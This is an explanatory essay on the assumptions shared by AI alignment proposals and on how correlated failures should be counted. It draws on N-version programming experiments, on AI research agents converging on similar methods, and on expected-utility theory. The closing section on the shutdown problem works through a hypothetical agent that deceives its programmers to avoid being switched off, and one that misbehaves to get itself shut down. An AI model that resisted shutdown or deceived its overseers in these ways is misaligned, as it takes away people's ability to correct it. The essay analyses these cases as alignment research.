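# Shared assumptions behind AI alignment proposals, and how to count their failures

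## What alignment proposals take for granted, and why it matters for counting failures

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build or use them intend. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad describe the problem as ensuring that AI systems have an appropriate set of values. They split it into a normative part, which is deciding what those values should be, and a technical part, which is roughly how to get them into the machine. The technical part is hard because developers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train a large network on data and reward the outputs they like, and they only partly understand how the resulting system works. One system may earn its rewards by doing what people want, and another by pleasing whoever gives the rewards. The two can look the same in training but behave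 very differently later, when they are more capable or the situation is new. Dale and Saad report that a growing number of AI researchers think leaving the problem unsolved risks catastrophe, up to human extinction.

Researchers have proposed many solutions to the alignment problem. A 2022 survey, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, lists the groups then at work and the problem each had chosen. One was making a video game to study how multiple actors might fail to coordinate. Another wanted an AI's reasoning to take place in ordinary language so that people could oversee it, and a third used causal models to study agents' incentives. Two projects can differ in every technical detail and still share assumptions about what an AI is and whom it works for. If those assumptions are wrong, both projects fail for the same reason, and recording two separate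 failures counts the same mistake twice.

### Proposals, premises and failure modes

An *alignment proposal* is a way of making an AI system act as its developers or users intend, stated precisely enough that it can fail. "Train the model on human ratings of its answers" is a proposal, at least once someone specifies who rates what, but "make the AI care about people" is too vague. An *attempt* is one serious effort to make a proposal work, with a result that someone can judge as a success or failure. A proposal can be attempted many times, so ten failed attempts might mean ten bad proposals or one proposal that ten teams could not get to work.

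Every proposal has technical premises specific to its method. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce the kind of outputs that people rate highly, so it needs raters who can recognise a good answer. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, so the truth needs to be easier to argue for than a falsehood. If the premise about debate is false, debate is likely to fail, but human feedback may still work.

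A *failure mode* is a condition under which a technique may fail to provide safety. Dung and Mai require only a "non-negligible chance" of failure, so a technique can have a failure mode and still work most of the time. Often the condition is that a premise researchers rely on is false. For example, debate has a failure mode in which judges believe clever falsehoods as readily as truths. Dung and Mai call this failure mode specific because it affects a narrow family of similar methods. General failure modes can affect techniques that have almost nothing in common technically. A sudden jump in AI capability might be one. Another is a developer's unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system.

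A *framing assumption* is a premise about what the problem is, which researchers adopt before they design any solution and often leave unstated. One example is the premise that there is one party, or one agreed will, for the AI to serve. Debate has a judge. Human feedback usually has many raters, but training commonly combines their scores into a single measure of reward. Both methods are therefore designed as though there were one verdict to learn. A fair rough test for a framing assumption is whether it remains when the method changes. If human feedback replaces debate, the premise that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood is no longer needed, but the premise of a single verdict remains.

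The distinction between framing assumptions and general failure modes is not perfectly sharp, because a false framing assumption is also a general failure mode of every proposal that rests on it. But a system might learn the single verdict flawlessly and pass every check its designers thought of, even though the people it was supposed to serve never had a single verdict. Someone who inspects the technique for weak points will probably miss this mistake, because it is in the statement of the problem.

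### Four framing assumptions

Four such assumptions come up again and again, both in alignment work and in criticism of it:

- The AI is an *expected-utility maximizer*, an agent whose choices one can represent as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value.
- There is a *Cartesian boundary* between the AI and its environment, a sharp, fixed line that only defined inputs and outputs cross.
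- The AI's *ontology*, the set of objects and properties in which it describes the world, stays fixed enough that the concepts in its goal keep their meaning.
- The AI has one *principal*, a person or a group with one agreed will on whose behalf it acts.

All of these are simplifications. People who use them usually know that, and some defend them outright. *Types and Degrees of Alignment*, an essay on the different things one might want an AI to do, concludes that developers must pick at most one of them as the primary target: "A machine cannot serve two masters any more than a man can." It argues that people can put a machine under any amount of stress, and that the machine's added intelligence makes the difficulty even clearer.

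A premise is not suspect merely because everyone holds it. Engineers all assume that energy is conserved, and nobody thinks they should hedge against that being false. A shared assumption is a problem only if it is false, because the number of people relying on it then gives no protection.

### Ten failures, or one?

Suppose ten research groups each try a different alignment method and all ten fail. If the groups had nothing relevant in common, this would be strong evidence that the problem is not *tractable*, meaning that it can't be solved with roughly the amount of effort being considered. But suppose all ten wrongly assumed that the concepts in the AI's goal would stay fixed, and each failed for that reason. An eleventh group that made the same assumption would have failed too, and nobody has yet tried a method that doesn't rely on it.

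The counting question is how many *independent* failures would provide the same evidence as the failures the observer has seen. This number is the *equivalent number of attempts*. For the ten groups, it might be close to ten or little more than one.

Independence has a precise meaning here. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is how likely B is once one knows that A has happened. To calculate it, take the probability that both happen and divide by the probability of A:

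P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Two failures are *independent* when learning of one does not change the probability of the other, so P(B | A) = P(B). The probability of both is then P(A) × P(B), and the probability of ten mutually independent failures all happening is the product of their ten probabilities.

A shared assumption makes the failures of different groups correlated. Suppose every group assumes that the problem is tractable, and there is a 50% chance that this is true. If it is true, each group independently has an 80% chance of success. If it is false, every group fails. The chance that a given group fails is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the chance that two given groups both fail is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52. If the first group fails, the chance that the second also fails is therefore 0.52 / 0.6, or about 87%, compared with 60% when the first group's result is unknown.

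The gap is much larger with ten groups. Ten independent groups, each with a 60% chance of failing, would all fail about six times in a thousand, while the ten groups that share the assumption all fail about half the time. An observer who wrongly treated them as independent would think their joint failure very unlikely if the problem were tractable, and would conclude that it probably was not.

In this example, the failures are conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent once we know whether the assumption is true, because the remaining luck is separate for each group. A more serious calculation would also need to hold tractability fixed, as this example does. If nobody knows whether the problem is tractable, each failure makes it slightly more likely that the problem is intractable, and therefore that the next group will fail too, even if the groups share nothing else. The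 independence that matters for counting failures is therefore independence given that the problem is tractable.

The same arithmetic applies in safety engineering, where people stack several protections in the hope that at least one will hold. Dung and Mai, who examine how far current alignment techniques overlap, imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is still 0.1, and the nine extra techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai are asking whether protections will hold in the future, while counting failures concerns attempts that have already failed. Overlap makes a stack of protections weaker than it looks, but it also makes a string of failed attempts less discouraging than it looks.

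### What people conclude from failed attempts

People draw large conclusions from failure in this field. The best-known case concerns corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for many years, looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without actively trying to bring it about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the institute "tried and failed". He also argued that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, since an agent that is switched off cannot reach its goal, and said that the whole approach of building a corrigible AI looks unworkable. The failed search is plainly meant to support that view, though it is not his main argument.

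Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the failure is "not much evidence" of unworkability. Christiano argues that society has spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky moves too quickly from the defects of one implementation to pessimism about a whole line of research, since future researchers can choose other implementations. Christiano still thinks the difficulty "may well be very hard" to overcome, and that we mostly don't know how hard it is. A run of failures may therefore be weak evidence either because the attempts were few and small or, separately, because they were many but shared the same assumptions.

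The essay *The Control Problem* takes the inference further than Yudkowsky, who does not claim to have proved that alignment is impossible in principle. It compares the search for safe advanced AI with the search for a perpetual motion machine, which clever people continued for centuries although no such machine could exist. It concedes that flight also once looked impossible, so the historical record alone does not settle much. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had bet tens of millions of dollars on technical research that makes sense only if a solution exists, and the essay asks whether it should spend a few million investigating whether one does. That seems reasonable whatever one thinks of the comparison. An impossibility proof would also remove the need to decide how to count failures, but only for systems that fit the proof's definitions, and a framing assumption can go unnoticed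 in a definition as easily as in a proposal.

MIRI has turned toward communications and policy. Harlan Stewart explained in the institute's newsletter that it had become "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve alignment in time. The time limit matters because a problem can be tractable given fifty years and hopeless given five. In the discussion around *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one commenter saw a drawback to blanket pessimism about technical approaches. An international treaty to stop AI development is more likely if technical experts favour it, and they will need reasons they can inspect to believe that stopping is a better plan than trying hard at alignment.

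Smaller decisions depend on the same kind of judgement, and two competent teams can look at much the same evidence and disagree about which line of work it counts against. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to problems where it could check its progress on today's systems. The team was partly influenced by a case at the AI company Anthropic, where a simple way of steering a model's internal activity did better than more complex methods. Anthropic's researchers have continued to work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into pieces that are easier to interpret, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as a valuable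 tool.

### Calls to state the foundations openly

Some alignment researchers worry that their field is less varied than it looks. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the dominant practice rests on three commitments, "whether implicitly followed or explicitly endorsed": that preferences represent human values adequately, that human rationality amounts to maximizing the satisfaction of preferences, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more humans. Their list only partly overlaps with the four assumptions above because it focuses more on people than on machines, and there is no agreed list. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), which introduced a research incubator called Refine, complained that the available mentorship centred on a few existing directions.

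Some writers call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has not yet settled on common foundations, but not everyone agrees. In a comment on *Paradigm building from first principles*, an alignment researcher who reads widely outside the effective altruism movement reported seeing this description almost only on that movement's forum and on two related ones, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The researcher agreed that authors everywhere want new ideas. Still, someone who surveys only the agendas on those forums may find a uniformity that the wider field lacks.

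Contributors to alignment forums have asked researchers to write down what their agendas assume and why success would matter, and to invite outsiders to challenge the premises as well as the results. Most sciences can do without this, because experiments expose a bad framework's wrong predictions and people eventually abandon it, even if they never listed what they took for granted. Alignment researchers can rely less on this kind of correction, because the systems they care most about are more capable than any they can test. Christiano expects to learn a great deal from experiment and trial and error, but he agrees that the field will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for its highest-level questions, because developers can build valuable AI products without solving alignment and nothing forces them to solve it until late.

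Examining and stating an agenda's premises takes time away from research, because the people best able to do it are mostly the researchers themselves. A harsh enough review could also lead people to abandon a promising idea before anyone has tried it. Even candid researchers can only write down the assumptions they have noticed.

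## Why separate efforts fail in the same way

If researchers can only write down the assumptions they have noticed, it would help for different people to overlook different things. Software engineers once based a method called *N-version programming* on that hope. Several teams write a program for the same job without consulting one another. The programs run side by side, and a voter passes on the majority output. If the programs go wrong independently, two out of three programs will rarely be wrong on the same input, and the system can be more reliable than any single program in it. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways had a pair that turned the signals red whenever they disagreed.

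The programs need to fail independently for the reliability sums to come out right, and for some years engineers simply assumed that they did.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption statistically. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program in Pascal. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All the students worked from one specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They told the students not to discuss the project and answered questions by email. Each program had to pass its own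 set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every program.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same one million random inputs. For each input they compared 241 results with those of a reference program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests. A single discrepancy counted as a failure. Even by this strict standard, six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

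Even independent programs sometimes fail together by chance, so the question was how often. Let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i, and let N be the number of programs. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p_N/(1 − p_N)]

where each term in the brackets swaps one program's success for a failure. What remains is the probability that two or more fail, P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over n inputs, the expected number of joint failures is n × P_more.

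For these programs that comes to about 127 in a million, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. To judge the gap, they calculated how many standard deviations the observed count K lay above the expected one:

z = (K − n × P_more) / √(n × P_more × (1 − P_more))

A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. They got 100.51.

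In 704 of the 1,255 cases, at least three programs failed together, and in two cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson recorded, we would expect less than one case of three or more failing together in the million tests.

They found 45 faults, roughly half of which involved two or more programs. Some faults were simple slips, such as forgetting to set a function's value on one path through the code. The recurring ones tended to be more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the rounded numbers a computer uses. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle they form, but forgot that the points are in line when the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees.

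Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that had it, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. The straight-line mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, also found that apparently different logical errors produced correlated failures, because some special cases cause trouble in several parts of a solution. Two alignment proposals with unrelated flaws could likewise fail in the same circumstances, and someone comparing their designs would have no reason to expect it.

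Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and some of his former students, objected that the students had followed no rigorous development process and that a better one would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had shown this. A NASA-led group had meanwhile studied 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the critics' own, and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. In the original experiment, distance and experience had done little to prevent correlated failures. Every correlated failure involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience had faults that were correlated with those of a student who had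 none.

Still, the experiment used one small task, and most of the programmers had less than a year's outside experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, not that N-version programming was useless.

### The same test with AI coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They kept the original specification, the 200-test screening and the million random inputs. Their 69 configurations combined 23 AI models, running in five coding tools, with three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the screening. Of those, 27 never failed on the million inputs, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

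If failures were independent, we would expect 115.36 joint failures, but Ron and colleagues observed 429 (z = 29.20). Changing the supplier of the coding tool did not reliably reduce the overlap. Among 158 pairs of failing programs that came from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the programming language did not remove the overlap either.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group decide by majority vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. They take this as strong evidence that the technique is useful with coding agents, even though the programs do not fail independently.

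The gain behind that average is very uneven. One program produced more than half of all the individual failures, and any two sound programs outvote it. The published counts are exactly what one would get if 18 programs shared a fault that shows up on the same 419 inputs, and two others shared a rarer one. Each of the 5,406 groups containing two or more of the 18 would then fail on all 419. On this reading, the common fault causes an average of about 157 failures per single program and about 131 per group of three. Voting removes nearly all the failures unique to one program, but only about a sixth of the shared ones.

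### Is the specification to blame, or the problem?

Knight and Leveson and their successors disagree about what causes the common faults. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the faults they found involved any ambiguity, inconsistency or deficiency in the specification. They blamed the cosine mistake on a poor grasp of numerical analysis. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to places where the specification is particularly hard or ambiguous.

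Alignment researchers face the same disagreement when several proposals fail in a row. The statement of the problem may have misled everyone, in which case someone should restate it and try again. Or the problem may have a hard part that people would get wrong however it was stated.

"Hard" and "ambiguous" should be kept separate here, because an ambiguity is in the specification, while a difficulty may come from the task itself. Ron and colleagues did find one real ambiguity. Programmers can test certain angles in two mathematically equivalent ways, but the specification also requires a rounded comparison, which makes the two ways give different answers in borderline cases.

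Most of the joint failures had a different source, a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle that passes through all of them has a radius of about 5. Programs written in Rust failed on these two conditions and no others, and they alone produced 419 joint failures, compared with 429 for the whole collection. Of the 48 programs, 27 had neither this fault nor any other. The detailed findings of Ron and colleagues therefore fit Knight and Leveson's explanation better than they fit the paper's own summary.

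However, neither experiment could have detected a specification that was clear but wrong, because programs were judged by whether they agreed with a reference program that followed the same specification. If the specification had listed the wrong conditions for launching a missile, programs that implemented it correctly would have agreed with one another and with the reference, and the experimenters would have recorded a perfect score. This would be pseudo-robustness, agreement that looks like confirmation but comes from a shared assumption. A false framing assumption in alignment is much more like a wrong specification than an ambiguous one, so Knight and Leveson's conclusion that their specification was not at fault offers little reassurance.

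The natural way to separate the two explanations is to vary the specification. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which researchers prepared two independent formal specifications and compared them, which exposed errors before anyone wrote the programs. In another, the programmers worked from specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all three. *Reliability via N-version programming?* reports no known published study of how much a shared specification contributes to common mistakes. The equivalent in alignment would be to compare proposals that make a given assumption with proposals that don't. If both kinds fail at the same point, the problem itself becomes the more likely explanation.

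### Difficulty as a common cause

Nobody needs to copy anyone else for failures to coincide. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in a mathematical model of redundant software. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, if one picks the program at random from all those that the developers might have written. On an easy input θ is close to zero, and on an awkward one it is higher. For two programs developed independently,

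P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how widely difficulty is spread around its average. The term (E[θ])² is what one would get from independence. Since a variance is never negative, joint failures are at least that common, and they are more common whenever difficulty varies.

Suppose programmers work separately on the same task. One input in a hundred is hard, half of all programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs picked at random would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. They would actually both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

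The earlier example, in which every research group relied on an assumption with a 50% chance of being true, has the same structure. There θ is 1 if the assumption is false and 0.2 if it is true, so its average is 0.6 and its variance is 0.16. The chance that two groups both fail is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, as before. In this example, the state of the world varies instead of the input, and the difference in θ between a good world and a bad one can make the equivalent number of attempts much smaller than the number of groups.

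*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* agrees that everything depends on the variance, but it treats the model as essentially conceptual because its quantities are so hard to estimate. Estimating them for alignment would be harder still, because we can run a program on a million inputs but have only one world in which to find out whether a framing assumption is true.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that all the programs come from the same kind of development process. Littlewood and Miller relaxed this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) by letting the teams use different methods, so an input may be hard for one method and easy for another. Their formula replaces the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. If each method fails only where the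 other does well, the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

So the kind of variety in a field matters. Hiring ten more teams to use a familiar method mostly produces more draws from the same distribution. Ron and colleagues interpret their results this way, concluding that a new language, tool or model is not a fundamentally different way of developing software. A new alignment technique that keeps the old framing may be a similarly superficial change, at least if the difficulty lies in the framing.

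### How alignment researchers come to share assumptions

The students in Virginia and California shared a specification and a general education. Alignment researchers often share much more, including teachers, reading lists and funders.

The fullest account of how this happens comes from the organiser of Refine, the research incubator that Conjecture ran from August to October 2022. The organiser wanted many more people attacking alignment from different angles, and thought three things stood in the way: newcomers got little feedback, they wrongly believed they needed a machine learning background or a command of all the previous literature, and they acquired what the organiser called "built-in ontological commitments". Almost every programme for training conceptual researchers relied on mentorship from existing ones, so newcomers also absorbed their mentors' idea of what the problem was.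 This made it hard for them to reach a very different approach later, even if they were free to choose any topic.

Texts and courses can do the same thing on a larger scale. The organiser thought that AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, was strongly influenced by the views of one researcher, Richard Ngo. Anyone who writes an introductory course has to choose some description of the problem, and students can't yet tell which parts of it are optional.

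The influence of funders is harder to document. Grant applicants usually have to persuade people who already have a view of the problem, and a funder may also hold an assumption, as Open Philanthropy did in betting that a solution exists. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, funded Refine. Established alignment researchers were to assess the participants' work at the end, so anyone who rejected the prevailing view would have needed to impress some of the people who developed it. The organiser would then help participants apply for grants and jobs.

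Refine was meant to weaken these influences so that its five participants would develop radically different agendas of their own. They worked with a generalist mentor who could see merit in almost any approach, rather than a specialist with an agenda to pass on. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people reason about alignment, then ten weeks producing ideas and getting criticism. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia.

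Conjecture's post-mortem, *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), gives the result by that standard as "0/5". Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training. Even so, the participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

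The organiser attributed much of the failure to recruitment. Refine had advertised on websites and chat servers of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, and the applicants were alike in many ways. Although they came from different countries, they had similar starting points, and the organiser wrote that there was no chance of ending up with a linguist or a sociologist. The teaching may not have helped either, since much of it was discussion of two ideas that the organiser favoured. One proposed remedy was to survey existing work early in the programme, because participants needed a detailed picture of the problem before they could do useful work quickly. That is sensible, but it would bring back some of the exposure to existing ideas that Refine had set out to reduce.

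Refine is weak evidence about what causes uniformity, because it had five participants, lasted three months and had no comparison group. Its result fits the view that a shared community narrows people's thinking before they arrive, but also the view that the problem itself leads anyone who studies it seriously to similar approaches. New directions may also be rare. One commenter in a later discussion thought the standard was harsh, and expected variations on current framings to be the most common kind of success even in a programme that did everything right.

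The organiser also came to doubt the goal, arguing in the post-mortem that training people to invent new agendas leaves the central question of what needs doing to the next generation, which is a poor bet if time is short. The organiser preferred to work on that question directly, and Conjecture planned no second cohort. The post-mortem also noted that SERI MATS, a larger training programme, was already producing conceptual researchers well. Commenters on the post-mortem pointed out that SERI MATS paired each newcomer with a mentor and had recruited almost entirely from the same communities. The organiser replied that SERI MATS was also trying to give participants a broader view of the field, and that the main part of Refine's purpose it probably would not cover was reaching people with very different backgrounds. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes a later effort by others, a retreat based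 on peer tutoring and "frame-finding", an attempt to work on the framing directly.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI systems now do some alignment research, which adds a new way for assumptions to spread. Copies of one model have all had the same training, so they are likely to share more assumptions than human researchers, who have at least had different lives.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) records what many AI research agents proposed. The agents all ran on one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and usually worked in teams of five. Each team tried to train a small AI model out of one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents wrote up 1,601 methods, and the best ones worked well and beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

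The methods varied little within each of the ten problems, and Chen and colleagues call each problem a "method monoculture". On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on one well-known paper from 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature on each problem. On two problems, however, the agents switched to a different kind of training about halfway through, once it began to score better.

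Chen and colleagues also tested whether different starting points would keep a team's methods varied. The teams worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. Some teams began with five different human ideas, some with one shared idea, and some with none. The researchers sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured the spread in bits, where 0 means every method belongs to one family and 3 means all eight are equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which means almost all their methods belonged to one family. The teams with human ideas did no better in the end than those without.

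Knight and Leveson's programmers converged while working in isolation, whereas these agents read the same survey of past research and could see one another's results and code. Chen and colleagues wanted the agents to build on each other's work, and this may have helped. In a single run where the agents could not see each other's results, they closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy, compared with 23.3% in the normal setup. Some of the convergence presumably happened because agents noticed what worked. Across the ten problems, teams that explored more widely did not score better.

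Chen and colleagues did get more novel methods when they ran two more teams whose proposals had to pass an AI judge that rejected unsurprising ideas. The judge's novelty score for the winning method rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human researchers' ideas had scored 36 and 41, so the judge rated the agents' ordinary work as no more conventional than theirs. The novel methods matched or beat the usual ones on the standard tests that the agents were trying to improve on. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, the novel method was much safer than the usual one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

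All of this variety was in the methods. Chen and colleagues chose the benchmarks, and no agent could propose that a benchmark measured the wrong thing. To see how much that choice mattered, they ran three teams of eight agents on jailbreaks and gave each team a single benchmark to improve on. The teams trained and scored 453 methods in total, and every team made progress on its own benchmark. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's best method on three related benchmarks that the team had not seen, and the average change was close to zero. In the main experiment, each team had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and the leading method for every problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

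## The assumption that an AI maximizes expected utility

Much of alignment theory is based on an imagined advanced AI that acts to make a single number, its utility, as large as possible on average. Like the AI research agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments, this AI can choose its methods but not the score it is trying to raise. If capable AI systems don't work this way, a proposal designed to control such an agent may be solving the wrong problem.

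### Four axioms and what they give

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this picture its standard foundation in 1944. They started from preferences and derived the numbers. Their agent chooses between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It *weakly prefers* X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. It *strictly prefers* X to Y if it also does not rank Y at least as high as X. The theorem concerns agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

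- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers one to the other, or each to the other.
- *Transitivity*: if it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- *Independence*: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it still does so when the same chance of some third lottery Z dilutes both.
- *Continuity*: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

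If an agent satisfies all four, and only then, we can assign a number u(x) to every outcome x so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

E[u] = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to outcome A, 6 to B and 0 to C. It will choose B for certain over an even chance of A or C, because the gamble has an expected utility of only 5. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling all the utilities or adding 100 to each leaves every choice the same.

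An agent counts as an expected-utility maximizer if its choices fit the formula, whether or not it calculates anything internally. The axioms also don't limit what it values.

Completeness rules out *preferential gaps*, in which an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. It still looks the most harmless of the four axioms, since an agent has to choose something. Someone who is indifferent between two identical banknotes will take whichever one comes with an extra penny. But if someone has a preferential gap between a career in medicine and one in music, they will probably still be undecided when the medical job pays a pound more.

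### How the assumption enters alignment work

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues break the commitments they criticise into four theses, which together they call the preferentist approach:

- People's behaviour is roughly that of someone maximizing the satisfaction of preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- Rational agency consists in maximizing expected utility, and people should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
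- An AI aligned with one person should maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI aligned with several people should maximize the satisfaction of their aggregated preferences, which raises separate problems about whose preferences count.

They think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, usually relies on a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes choice c is

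P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

where U is the person's utility and β measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. If one answer has utility 2 and another has utility 1, a rater with β = 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time. Developers run the inference backwards, from the ratings to the utilities, and then train the AI to produce outputs that score highly. The utility function starts as a description of people and ends up as the machine's objective.

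This model cannot represent two options as incomparable. If raters split evenly between a kind answer and a blunt one, the model gives both the same utility, even if the raters thought kindness and frankness could not be measured on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such values with several numbers, or with ranges, instead of a single score.

Researchers also describe failures in terms of utility. If a system learns the wrong goal in training, they typically picture a mismatch between the utility function it learned and the one its developers intended, so the natural remedy is to bring the two closer together. The shutdown problem is a useful test of this way of thinking because researchers have stated the problem precisely enough to prove where the thinking goes wrong.

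### The shutdown problem and utility indifference

MIRI's failed search for a corrigible agent began with expected-utility maximizers. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagined such an agent with a shutdown button. For almost any utility function, the agent can achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. The researchers wanted a small model for studying resistance to correction, and did not expect anyone to attach literal buttons to advanced AI.

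In the model, the agent takes an action a₁, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent then observes the result o and takes a final action a₂. The programmers have written a normal utility function U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown function U_S, which gives a high value to shutting down safely. The task is to combine them into one function U that meets five requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button. It must have no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to cause it. Any new agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should maximize U_N.

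The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Each function's scale is arbitrary on its own, but the scales matter once we join the two. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, and there is a 50% chance of a press. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If deceiving the programmers lowers the value of carrying on to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it deceives them. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem, because the agent will now accept some loss to get itself shut down and might behave badly on purpose so that somebody presses the button.

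Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already considered an AI guarded by a person with a finger on a detonator, and proposed making the AI indifferent to what that person did. Soares and colleagues adapted the idea by adding a correction term f to the shutdown case:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) without a press

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) after a press

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

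The correction f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8 if the agent leaves the button alone, so it expects 10 whether or not anyone presses. If it uses deception, it expects 9 either way, so deception now only lowers its expected utility. Because f does not depend on the final action, an agent that sees a press takes the action that scores highest under U_S, which is to shut down.

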